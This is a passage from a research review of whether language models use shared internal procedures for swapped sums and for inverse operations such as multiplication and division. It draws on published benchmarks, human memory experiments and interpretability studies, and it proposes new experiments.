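The count probably covers both directions, as the main text says. Independent errors should produce no more than about 12,500 one-way disagreements at any accuracy, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, although the five-of-ten rule loosens this limit slightly. The count for Llama3.1-8B is 13,324. If these were all in one direction, getting A + B right would make the model less likely to get B + A right, and it is hard to see what could cause that. Differences in difficulty should have the opposite effect, because a long sum is hard in either order. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), for example, reports accuracy of 97.7–99.6% on written-out addition with two-digit numbers and lower accuracy with four and six digits.

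So success in one order probably does predict success in the other. Some of this may be due to difficulty, but length seems to explain only a little. Qwen2.5-7B got 99% of sums right with one to three digits and 56% with 18 to 20. If the six length groups were equally large and errors were independent within each group, there would be about 14,000 disagreements, counting both directions. If errors were independent and every sum had the average accuracy, there would be 15,900. The reported number of disagreements, 7,442, is far below both estimates. Other kinds of difficulty, such as the number of carries, may explain part of the remaining dependence, and a shared procedure with occasional errors would also explain it.

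The paper's argument that frequent violations show pattern matching is therefore weak. On the more plausible reading of the count, models mostly get both orders right or both wrong. Yan and colleagues have released their dataset and the code that generates it, so anyone could rerun the open models and count the two directions separately.

### Why the two thresholds differ at temperature zero

The two thresholds give different counts even at temperature zero, where all ten decodes of a question should be identical and a pair should therefore disagree in all ten or in none. For Llama3.1-8B, 13,324 pairs pass the lower threshold and only 4,546 pass the higher one. In the other 8,778 pairs, about two-thirds of the violations, the disagreement appeared in some decodes and not in others. That share is 60% for Llama3-8B and 54% for Qwen2.5-7B.

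Yan and colleagues do not explain this. One possible cause is rounding in the computer's calculations, which can vary with how many other questions it is processing at once. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward may change. However, rounding would have to alter a surprisingly large number of answers to explain these figures, so an unreported difference in the settings is also possible.

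The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question asked in the same order, so some of the disagreement between A + B and B + A would also have appeared between two runs of A + B. Kahana's same-direction memory tests controlled for this. The ten decodes would allow the same comparison here, by counting how often two decodes of A + B differ, but the paper doesn't report it.

At temperature 0.7, random sampling creates false disagreements under the lower threshold and hides real ones under the higher one. Suppose we compare the ten decodes of A + B with those of B + A one by one. If the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly in both orders, the pair has no order effect but would still count as a violation about 16% of the time under the five-of-ten rule. A pair with a 90% chance in one order and a 10% chance in the other has a large order effect, yet it would meet the strict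 criterion only about 12% of the time, because the model would have to be right all ten times in the first order and wrong all ten times in the second.

Larger Llama models sometimes had more violations than smaller ones, which Yan and colleagues take as a challenge to the idea that scale brings a deeper understanding of arithmetic. But if a larger model's answers vary less from draw to draw, more of its order effects will persist across ten draws. Llama3.1-70B has 253 strict violations and Llama3.1-8B has 6, but order could still influence the smaller model more.

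### Replacing the digits with symbols

Yan and colleagues got their most dramatic result by replacing the ten digits with letters, a change that has little to do with operand order. The letter u stood for 0, d for 1, a for 2 and so on, and they gave the models a table of sums such as d + d = a. Accuracy fell from 99.81% to 7.51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 93.39% to 9.59% for GPT-4o, and from 98.92% to 16.14% for DeepSeek-V3. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons at length before it answers scored highest, at 55.99%.

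This test measures whether a model can add in a notation it has just been given. A commutative pair keeps the notation and changes only the order of the operands. A model could fail on every symbolic sum and still treat both orders alike, or it could add perfectly in any notation by using two separate procedures. Low accuracy also leaves few chances for the two orders to disagree. Llama3.1-8B has 49 violations on symbolic sums at temperature 0.7 under the five-of-ten rule, but it gets only 0.57% of those sums right, so the low count doesn't show that it respects commutativity.

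Even as a test of whether models know the rule, the collapse has another possible explanation, because the chance of an error grows with each column. In one breakdown by length, Qwen2.5-7B got 55.4% of symbolic sums right with one to three digits, 24.3% with four to six, 9.4% with seven to nine and 3.7% with ten to twelve. A procedure that gets each column right just under 75% of the time would score about 55% on two columns, 23% on five, 9% on eight and 4% on eleven. The figures therefore fit a model that follows the column method but often makes mistakes. In another breakdown in the same appendix, the same model's accuracy falls from 29% to 0.07% between the two shortest groups, which is too steep for this explanation. Yan and colleagues remark that the steady decline on symbols looks more like an algorithm than the results on ordinary digits do.

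The instructions make a large difference as well. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary stating which digit each symbol stood for, and accepted answers in ordinary digits. With strings of meaningless letters as symbols, GPT-4o got 94% right and DeepSeek-V3 100%. The test used only five sums of three- to five-digit numbers, each repeated ten times, so it was much easier than one with numbers of up to 20 digits. The models could also translate the sum back into digits and add as usual, whereas the other prompt told them to work through the columns in the new symbols. Together, the two studies suggest that models have trouble carrying out long calculations in unfamiliar symbols, not with the symbols themselves.

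De Leeuw and colleagues found that the choice of symbols affects accuracy. When the symbols were words that together formed a simple question, such as one about the capital of France, GPT-4o's accuracy on the same five sums dropped to 40%. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, still scored 94%.

The symbolic prompt comes close to testing commutativity because its table gives each sum in only one order. For example, the table contains d + u but not u + d, so when u appears above d in a column, a model has to swap them before it can look up the result. The paper does not report whether models make more mistakes in such columns.

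Training on one notation did not carry over to the other. After fine-tuning on sums in digits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 97.17% on digits and 0.00% on symbols. After fine-tuning on symbolic sums, it scored 30.66% on symbols, and its accuracy on digits fell from 83.00% to 0.00%. That drop suggests that fine-tuning damaged an ability the model already had, so it is weak evidence about whether the two notations shared a procedure beforehand. Yan and colleagues did not run the corresponding test for operand order, which would be to fine-tune on A + B alone and then test B + A.

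In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Chang and Wu (2024) trained models on tasks that required commutativity, for "+" and for an invented operator, ⊕, without showing them every ordering. Models trained on 3,000 examples memorized them and did poorly on new cases, but models trained on 10,000 to 20,000 got more than 99% of new cases right. The models did no better with "+" than with ⊕, so they were probably not relying on numerical calculation. A network can evidently learn from examples that order doesn't matter, but these results don't show whether a large chat model has done so for ordinary addition.

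### Subtraction with a negative answer

Swapping the numbers in a subtraction changes the answer (7 − 3 is 4, but 3 − 7 is −4). An equivalent form of a − b is −b + a, which reverses the order but keeps each number's sign. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested both forms on eight pretrained models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. Half the problems had a positive answer and half a negative one. The main tests used numbers that the model reads as one token, which were 0 to 9 for the Qwen3 and Gemma-2 models and 0 to 999 for Llama-3 and OLMo-2. The models ran at temperature zero and had to answer immediately.

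Several models that added almost perfectly got only a little over half of the subtractions right. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored nearly 100% on addition and about 57% on subtraction. Most of the errors were in problems with a negative answer. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-27B were almost always right when a was larger than b, and right less than 5% of the time when a was smaller. The pattern was the same for −b + a and similar for numbers that span several tokens.

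Many of the wrong answers were correct except for a missing minus sign. The table shows this, in per cent, for a − b when the answer is negative. "Instruction-tuned" means the version of the model with the further training.

| Model | Correct | Correct if the sign is ignored | Correct after five solved examples | The same, ignoring the sign | Instruction-tuned version, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
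| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0 | 95.6 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100 |

Without examples, only the OLMo-2 models and Qwen3-14B got the size of the answer right more than half the time. With five solved examples, the other models got the size right around 90% of the time or more, but their accuracy on the sign improved little. Gemma-2-9B, given the examples, got the size right in 96% of problems but never got the sign right.

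The forms 3 − 7 and −7 + 3 differ in the order of the numbers and the signs in front of them, but the model succeeds on both when the answer is positive and fails on both when it is negative. In both forms, accuracy jumps once the scorer ignores the sign. If the model answered each form from its own stored patterns, we might expect it to fail on different problems in each. The simplest explanation is that both forms depend on a common step, producing the minus sign at the start of the answer, and that this step usually fails.

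The matching failures are limited evidence of a shared procedure. Jobanputra and colleagues report the accuracy of each form, not whether the same problems fail in both. An item-by-item comparison would add little, because a model that gets under 5% right in both forms will fail on nearly every pair whether or not the forms share a procedure. Identical wrong answers are weak evidence too. If the model used a different procedure in each form to find the size of the answer, and then dropped the sign, it would still reply "4" to both forms of the example above. It could also have learned to omit the minus sign separately in each procedure if negative answers were rare in the training texts. If the forms do share a step, it comes at the end of the calculation, so it leaves open whether the model subtracts in the same way in both.

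Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on three of the models to test whether information about the sign was missing inside the network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity, in this case whether the answer should be positive or negative. On single-token numbers, final-layer probes were right 100% of the time for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and 99.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models therefore still had the information at the last layer but usually failed to output the minus sign when the answer was negative. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The sign depends only on which number is larger, and the network might have compared them without using the result to choose the first token.

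This also shows that swapped operands can produce agreement for the wrong reason. A model that drops the minus sign answers "4" to both 7 − 3 and 3 − 7, as if subtraction were commutative. The probes could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly, so the identical answers don't mean that the model ignores the order of the numbers.

The instruction-tuned versions scored above 90% in almost every case, so the failure is not a fixed limit of these networks. OLMo-2's additional training data, which is public, includes subtractions with negative answers, and Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that these examples caused the improvement. The instruction-tuned models could also write up to 500 tokens, compared with 20 for the pretrained ones, so written reasoning may have helped.

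### Multiplication, and models from 2026

A brief search found no published test of operand order in multiplication, and none on models released in 2026. Yan and colleagues extended their symbol test to multiplication and subtraction but counted commutativity violations only for addition. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), reliance on external tools increasingly overshadows research on models' own arithmetic. A chat system that uses a calculator for both 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 will get the same result, but that isn't evidence of how the network itself multiplies.

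The data for such a test already exist. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems. These include all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, which form 4,005 commutative pairs once the 90 squares are excluded. The models answered at temperature zero with at most ten tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning. They also made many mistakes, which a test of dependence requires. Qwen3.5-2B was right on 66.6% of the problems in the three smallest size groups, most of which are these two-digit products. At that accuracy, independent errors would make about 1,780 of the 4,005 pairs disagree. Bolton and colleagues do not compare the two orders, but their code is public.

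Their main finding was that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even like the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for guessing. A correct 4, for example, was much more likely to become a 2 or a 6 than a 3 or a 5. If these same-parity errors were spread evenly over the four possible digits, two unrelated mistakes in the tens digit would match about 22% of the time, compared with 11% if all nine wrong digits were equally likely. If 47 × 86 and 86 × 47 came out with the same wrong tens digit, that would therefore be weaker evidence of a shared procedure than it seems.

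## Inverse operations: multiplication and division, addition and subtraction

The questions 7 × 8 and 56 ÷ 8 have different answers, so a single stored answer cannot work for both. A shared record would have to hold 7, 8 and 56 together, so that any two of them retrieve the third. Psychologists have looked for such records in people since the 1990s, and their experiments show how to test for them in a language model.

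### What people seem to store

Adults usually recall simple products instead of working them out. According to the identical elements model, which Rickard, Healy and Bourne proposed in 1994, memory has one record for each combination of two given numbers and the operation required. Rickard and Bourne (1996) explain in *Some Tests of an Identical Elements Model of Basic Arithmetic Skills* that 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 use the same record, because order doesn't matter in multiplication, but 28 ÷ 4 and 28 ÷ 7 have one each. The record used depends on the operation the person has to perform, not the printed sign, so 4 × ? = 28 uses the record for 28 ÷ 4. The numbers 4, 7 and 28 therefore take up three records.

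If this is right, practising one problem should help only with problems that use the same record. In the 1994 experiment, people practised multiplications and divisions in three one-hour sessions, then took a test that included altered versions of the practised problems. They answered 4 × 7 only about 80 milliseconds more slowly if they had practised it as 7 × 4 than if they had practised it as 4 × 7. If they had practised the same numbers only as a division, they were about 350 milliseconds slower and made about three times as many errors. Practice on a division helped mainly with that exact division.

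People were still faster on the altered problems than they had been at the start, so practice on the inverse might have helped a little. Rickard and Bourne checked this by adding problems that nobody had practised in either form. Twenty-four students practised 16 problems 90 times each. On the test, when students had practised a multiplication problem as a division, they made about as many errors on it as on a new problem. Rickard and Bourne conclude that practice did not carry over between the operations.

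The rival account is that people divide by recalling a multiplication. To solve 63 ÷ 7, they ask themselves what times 7 makes 63. *On the interrelation of multiplication and division in secondary school children* (Huber, Fischer and colleagues, 2013) cites a Canadian study in which children reported how they solved such problems. The share who used multiplication rose from 48.8% in grade 5 to 71.0% in grade 7, while direct recall of the division fact stayed at about 16%. Rickard revised his model in 2005 so that adults with low or intermediate skill divide through multiplication, and only the highly skilled have separate division records.

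Huber and colleagues reasoned that, if so, skill in the two operations should be less closely linked in more able pupils. They tested 392 German fifth and sixth graders from two types of secondary school. After controlling for intelligence, short-term memory and skill in adding and subtracting, they found a stronger link in the school type with the higher-achieving pupils, the opposite of what they expected. Perhaps even these pupils had not reached the level at which the records separate. The scores were also totals from timed tests, so they show that children who are good at multiplying tend to be good at dividing, but not whether a child who knows 7 × 8 also knows 56 ÷ 8.

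Researchers disagree about whether practice on one operation carries over to its inverse. In a 2008 experiment by Campbell and Robert, people practised some problems as multiplications (7 × 5 = ?) and others as factoring (6 = ? × ?). They later multiplied faster on problems they had practised as factoring than on new ones, and the reverse also held. A large replication project found no such benefit. Bressan (2019), in *Confounds in "Failed" Replications*, objects that the people in the replication hardly learned anything. They received no feedback, and after 20 rounds of practice one group was still making ten times as many errors as its counterpart in the original study. The objection is reasonable, though Bressan has a stake because the same project failed to replicate one of her own studies. If she is right, the replication is weak evidence either way, and the original finding still needs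 an independent test.

Even a real benefit could come from a shared record or from mediation, the psychologists' term for solving one problem by way of another. If people answer 56 ÷ 8 by recalling 7 × 8, practising 7 × 8 will speed up both. *The Representation of Multiplication and Division Facts in Memory* claims to have found a benefit without mediation. It also cites a 2009 experiment in which practising sums such as 3 + 2 sped up subtractions such as 5 − 2. The experimenters took this as evidence of a shared record.

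A result in *Arithmetic learning in advanced age* (Zamarian, Scherfler and colleagues, 2018) fits mediation better. The researchers trained people for five days on multiplications such as 28 × 3, then tested them on the matching divisions, such as 84 ÷ 3, without telling them about the connection. Among the 25 younger adults, those with better executive functions (the abilities people use to plan and to switch between tasks) applied what they had learned to division better. A stronger shared record should help anyone who has learned the multiplication, whereas mediation also requires the person to notice that the multiplication is relevant. But this is a correlation in a small group, and people with better executive functions may have learned more from the training.

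### What each account predicts for a language model

Most of this evidence consists of response times. These don't help in studying a language model that answers immediately, because a single pass through the network takes the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. Researchers instead have to rely on which questions the model gets right, or on the probability it assigns to the right answer.

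The same three accounts are possible. A model may have learned division facts separately from multiplication facts, may find quotients from its multiplication facts, or may use one procedure for both operations. The questions 7 × 8, 56 ÷ 8 and 7 × ? = 56 can help distinguish these accounts, because each requires finding one of the same three numbers from the other two.

| Account | If the model gets 7 × 8 wrong | If the model gets 7 × 8 right |
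|---|---|---|
| Separate division facts | It does as well on 56 ÷ 8 and 7 × ? = 56 as on other divisions of similar difficulty | The same |
| Division through multiplication facts | It usually gets both of the others wrong | It may still get either wrong, because it also has to find the missing factor |
| One procedure for both | It usually gets both of the others wrong | It usually gets both of the others right |

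Only the account in which the model divides by using multiplication predicts an asymmetry. If it is right, there should be many cases in which the model can multiply but not divide, and hardly any of the reverse. The model might also do better on 7 × ? = 56 than on 56 ÷ 7, because the first is already written as a multiplication.

To test that, the researcher should include 56 ÷ 7 as a fourth question. Its answer is 8, the same as for 7 × ? = 56, whereas 56 ÷ 8 is 7. If a model answers 7 × ? = 56 correctly but fails on 56 ÷ 7, the division notation is causing the difficulty, since the calculation is the same.

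A model that works by heuristics might not fit any of the three accounts. To find 4,042 ÷ 86, one heuristic could place the answer between 40 and 50. Another could use the last digits. Because 4,042 ends in 2 and 86 ends in 6, a whole-number answer must end in 2 or 7, which leaves only 42 and 47. For 47 × 86, the heuristics would have to narrow down a four-digit product instead, so the two questions might share very few heuristics even though the model has memorized neither answer.

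### Why lower accuracy in division doesn't show separate storage

Language models are often better at one operation than at its inverse. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models two numbers and a written procedure of 5 to 95 steps, each combining earlier results. Some procedures used only addition, and others only subtraction, multiplication or division. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 34.74% higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, and it differed by 10.09% between addition and subtraction. Both figures appear to be percentage points.

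Repeated multiplication produces enormous numbers, which is an obvious explanation for the larger gap and has nothing to do with storage. The median correct answer in the multiplication procedures was about 6 × 10³¹, and the largest was above 10¹⁹⁰. Division results ranged from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to 10³⁵, while no addition result reached 10,000. Panda and colleagues say that such extreme values probably make errors worse. The figure also groups multiplication with division, so it doesn't show the gap between them.

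Addition and subtraction do form an inverse pair, and their results were closer in size. But a small difference in accuracy per step can become a large one over a long procedure. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of addition steps and 99.2% of subtraction steps right, a difference of 0.3 percentage points, and that its errors are independent. Over 50 steps, it will complete 78% of the addition procedures without a mistake but only 67% of the subtraction procedures, a difference of 11 points. The model could use the same method for both operations and still be slightly worse at subtraction, for instance because it sometimes drops the minus sign from a negative result.

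Panda and colleagues also didn't pair each multiplication with the division that undoes it, so their averages can't show whether a model that gets a multiplication wrong also gets the matching division wrong.

The order in which a model learns the operations raises a similar problem. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 90,000 arithmetic problems in Indonesian, with numbers of up to three digits. Each example included written steps based on GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works through numbers from left to right. The model learned addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, then division. By the end, it answered more than 80% of new problems correctly overall.

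In this case, the model probably builds division on top of multiplication, because its training texts use a method that relies on multiplication. The solver estimates each digit of the quotient, multiplies it by the divisor and lowers it if the product is too large. To divide 84 by 28, for example, the solver might try 4, find that 4 × 28 = 112 is too large, and go down to 3. A model that follows these steps can't divide reliably until it can multiply. Lumbantobing and Situngkir attribute the late improvement in division to this dependence.

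This shows that a network can learn to divide by using multiplication when its training texts include the steps. Other models may have learned division from texts that give only the answer, such as 56 ÷ 8 = 7, and may not use multiplication to divide. Learning division after multiplication would by itself be weak evidence that a model uses one to do the other, because a model that stores the two sets of facts separately could also learn division later if division problems were rarer in its training data or harder to learn.

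### Removing parts of the network

*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) was an early attempt to compare arithmetic operations inside a model. Yu and Ananiadou switched off parts of Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They concentrated on its 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), which carry information between positions in the text. They disabled one head at a time by setting its weights to zero, and each time tested the model on 1,600 two-digit arithmetic prompts.

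Disabling a single head usually lowered the model's accuracy by at most about 2%. Only three heads lowered overall accuracy by 10 points or more when disabled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each of those three disabled.

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads working | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| Without head 22 in layer 17 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
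| Without head 9 in layer 15 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| Without head 19 in layer 14 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |

Head 22 in layer 17 mattered most for both addition and subtraction. Division depended most on head 19 in layer 14, and multiplication on head 18 in layer 20. In a second comparison, the paper reports that removing the most important head for each operation caused a loss of 58.4% for addition, 52.6% for subtraction, 11.2% for multiplication and 71.8% for division.

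The two sets of figures don't agree on subtraction. The second set seems to give losses as a share of the original accuracy, because division's fall from 51.4% to 13.8% is a loss of 73%, close to the reported 71.8%. By that measure, subtraction's fall from 94.4% to 72.3% is a loss of 23%, well below the reported 52.6%. The head matters for subtraction on either figure, but it isn't clear whether it matters about as much as it does for addition or much less.

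The results show that addition and subtraction use some of the same components, but these may have little to do with the arithmetic facts themselves. Yu and Ananiadou found that for 3 + 5, the head activates later neurons that favour the answer "8". A component that helps to produce number words and digits would also be useful for 9 − 1, even if the model had learned the two facts separately. Yu and Ananiadou go further and suggest that the head stores what the model has memorized about single-digit addition and subtraction, because disabling it did similar damage to problems with one, two and three digits. But the damage would also be similar if the head only passed on information that both operations needed. The average losses also don't show whether removing the head makes the model fail on matching problems, such as 3 + 5 and 8 − 5.

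The clearest evidence on multiplication and division comes from disabling head 19 in layer 14, which removed most of the model's ability to divide but lowered its multiplication score by only about 5 points. The two operations therefore can't use exactly the same components, but they could still use the same multiplication facts. If the model divides by searching those facts for the missing factor, this head might carry out the search, and disabling it would ruin division while leaving multiplication almost intact.

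To test this, researchers can damage a model's multiplication and see whether division also fails, as it should if the model uses multiplication to divide but not if its division facts are separate. But Yu and Ananiadou found no single head that multiplication depends on heavily. Disabling the most important one reduced accuracy by only 11.2%, perhaps because other heads do the same work and make up for its loss. They also warn that different ways of disabling a component can give different results.

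### Matching the questions and changing one fact

A brief search found no published test that compares a language model's answers to inverse pairs item by item. None of the studies described above changes one arithmetic fact in a model and then checks the inverse fact, although such a study may exist elsewhere. Both experiments could be done with existing methods.

The first could use products of two-digit numbers, because current models rarely miss single-digit ones. At least one small open model gets many two-digit products wrong when it has to answer at once (see the discussion of swapped operands). The researcher would ask for 47 × 86, 4,042 ÷ 86, 47 × ? = 4,042 and 4,042 ÷ 47, each in a new conversation and without written reasoning. To control for difficulty, the researcher could add 4,128 ÷ 86, which is about as hard as 4,042 ÷ 86 but reverses a different multiplication, 48 × 86. If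 success on 47 × 86 predicts success on 4,042 ÷ 86 better than on 4,128 ÷ 86 across many such sets, then 47 × 86 and 4,042 ÷ 86 have something in common besides difficulty.

Matching mistakes would again be stronger evidence than matching successes. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) makes the same point about models that answer the same question in different languages. As with mothers and sons, the second question has to contain the mistake. If the model wrongly says that 47 × 86 is 4,022, the next question is 4,022 ÷ 86. The true answer is about 46.8, which a model might round to 47 without having stored the mistake, so only errors large enough to change the rounded answer are useful.

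The same problem affects the second experiment, which tests whether a false fact transfers from multiplication to division. Teaching the model that 7 × 8 = 54 would be a poor choice because 54 ÷ 8 is 6.75, which rounds to 7. Teaching it that 7 × 8 = 83 is better because 83 is a prime number that appears in no times table. The true answer to 83 ÷ 8 is about 10.4, so a model that replies "7" has almost certainly used the false fact. The researcher can also teach a fresh copy of the model the same falsehood as a division, 83 ÷ 8 = 7. With both lessons, the researcher can distinguish all three accounts.

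| Account | Answer to 83 ÷ 8 after the model learns 7 × 8 = 83 | Answer to 7 × 8 after the model learns 83 ÷ 8 = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate division facts | About 10.4 | 56 |
| Division through multiplication facts | 7 | 56 |
| One procedure for both | 7 | 83 |

The third question, 7 × ? = 83, is a further check. After the first lesson, the model should answer 8 if it uses its multiplication facts to find missing factors or has a single record for all three numbers. If division facts are separate, its answer should stay near the true value of 11.9. After the second lesson, the model should answer 8 only if it has a single record.

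The researcher would need the usual controls, such as checking that other multiplications and divisions by 7 and 8 stay correct. As with swapped sums, if the lesson changed only one operation, that wouldn't prove that the model had kept the two separate beforehand, because it might be unable to recall a newly learned fact in reverse, as in the reversal curse.

A good comparison would be 8 × 7. If the model also answers 83 to that, what it learned applies beyond the exact wording. If it does so but still gives the true answers to 83 ÷ 8 and 7 × ? = 83, it would show the pattern that Rickard and Bourne reported in people, in which a change to one multiplication affects both orders of the numbers but not the divisions.

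## What has been found inside models doing arithmetic

A model's answers to 27 + 45 and 45 + 27 are only indirect evidence of how it adds. Researchers with access to the weights can measure and change the network's parts while it adds. Several groups have done this and describe their findings very differently. Most of the experiments used models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

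### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four pretrained models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mostly with operands from 0 to 300. Besides attention heads, these models contain multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which use thousands of neurons to process the information at each position in the text.

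The researchers first used a method called activation patching to find the components that matter. They ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with what it had produced for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component mattered. Few attention heads mattered. In Llama3-8B, one head copies the first operand to the position of the equals sign, another copies the second operand, and a third copies the operator. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When the researchers kept only the important components and set everything else to its average activity, the resulting circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 matches the full model.

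The researchers then looked at single neurons. About 200 per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep the arithmetic working, or 3,200 across 16 layers for each operation. They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of operands and looked for patterns. Some neurons respond to a combination of both operands and directly raise the scores of fitting answers. Others respond to one operand and seem to pass information to later layers.

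A program labeled the neurons by type of heuristic. For a heuristic that should apply to k prompts, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", the program took the k prompts on which a neuron contributed most and counted how many of them the heuristic applied to. If at least 60% matched, the program gave the neuron that label. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons received at least one.

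Two experiments tested the labels by switching neurons off. In the first, the researchers switched off every neuron with a given label and retested prompts that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that fit the heuristic, and it fell less on prompts that did not. In the second, they worked out which heuristics should apply to a single prompt and switched off the neurons that best matched them. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

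The experiments show that the model needs these neurons and that the labels predict which ones it needs for a given prompt. They are weaker evidence that the model doesn't use a more orderly procedure, because a network that followed a compact algorithm would also fail without the neurons that implement it.

### What swapping does to each heuristic

The removal experiments did not compare the two orders of a sum, but the definitions of the heuristics imply how swapping the two numbers should affect each heuristic.

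| Type of heuristic | The neuron is active when, for example, | Effect of swapping the numbers in a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Range of an operand | the first number is between 0 and 50 | Activity changes if only one of the two numbers is in the range |
| Remainder or digits of an operand | the first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 | Activity changes if only one of the two numbers fits |
| Range of the result | the result is between 240 and 270 | None |
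| Remainder or digits of the result | the tens digit of the result is 5 | None |
| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | None, because the question stays the same |
| Several results | the result is 4, 5 or 7 | Not relevant, because this type was defined only for division |

A neuron can also respond to the same property in either operand. Nikankin and colleagues give four randomly chosen addition neurons from Llama3-8B as examples. One, in layer 17, is labelled as responding when either number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, so swapping the numbers should hardly affect it. Another, in layer 16, is labelled for first numbers up to 50 and up to 100, but for second numbers only up to 100, so its response probably depends on their order. The other two respond to the result and are both in the last layer, layer 31.

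The scores that the neurons add determine the answer. In simplified form, the score of answer r to the sum a + b is

S(r) = Σᵢ fᵢ(a, b) · vᵢ(r),

where fᵢ is the activity of neuron i and vᵢ(r) is how much the neuron raises r per unit of activity. In the following invented example, four rules choose between 62, 72 and 82.

| Rule | What it adds | 27 + 45 | 45 + 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 60 and 79 | 2 to 62 and 72 | active | active |
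| The result ends in 2 | 2 to 62, 72 and 82 | active | active |
| The first number is in the 20s and the second in the 40s | 1 to 72 | active | inactive |
| The first number is in the 40s and the second in the 20s | 0.5 to 72 | inactive | active |

For 27 + 45, 72 scores 5 and 62 scores 4, so the model answers 72. For 45 + 27, a different set of rules applies, but the model still answers 72, which scores 4.5 against 4 for 62. Suppose that training tuned the fourth rule badly, so that it adds 0.5 to 62 instead of 72. The model still answers 72 for 27 + 45, but for 45 + 27, 62 now scores 4.5 and 72 scores 4, so it answers 62. The rules about the result add the same amount to both scores, so only the rules that depend on order determine which is higher.

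Disagreements should therefore be most common where the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answer. A comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers fits this. On average, the prompts the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons than the prompts it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less.

Real neurons also don't match their labels exactly. Suppose a neuron responds to every sum with a result between 60 and 79 when the larger number comes first, but to only a fifth of them when the smaller number comes first. It would still match 60% of the list and count as a result heuristic, even though its response depends heavily on order. The labels alone therefore can't show how much of the mechanism is independent of order. Measuring that would require comparing each neuron's activity on a + b and b + a, using data already in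 the plots.

### Two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic released this small commercial model in October 2024. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. They then traced which features activated which others and checked important steps by changing the original model.

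Researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 uses two parallel paths. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The answer has to be close to 92 and end in 5, which leaves 95.

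When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This doesn't match the trace, so a model's explanation is poor evidence of whether it adds a + b and b + a the same way.

The lookup feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order. It also works outside ordinary sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature is the most direct evidence in these studies of a component that serves both orders, but it handles only one step of the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues trace 36 + 59 but not 59 + 36, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they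 have tried.

A feature that ignores order is harder to build than it may seem. Suppose a neuron receives an input u from the first number and an input v from the second, and becomes active when their total exceeds a threshold. Its totals for the last digits 6 and 9 obey

(u₆ + v₉) + (u₉ + v₆) = (u₆ + v₆) + (u₉ + v₉).

The left side contains the totals for 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, and the right side those for 6 + 6 and 9 + 9. If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the neuron will also respond to 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. One solution is to have one neuron for 6 + 9, another for 9 + 6, and a third in a later layer that responds when either of them is active. A lookup that ignores order may therefore depend on earlier neurons that each respond to only one order.

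If both paths work as described, 59 + 36 should also give a number that ends in 5, and most disagreements between the two orders should come from the approximate path. An estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85, but if the estimate for 59 + 36 were 89, the model would answer 85. The column method also gives 85 if it drops the carry, so an error of exactly ten in one order would fit both accounts.

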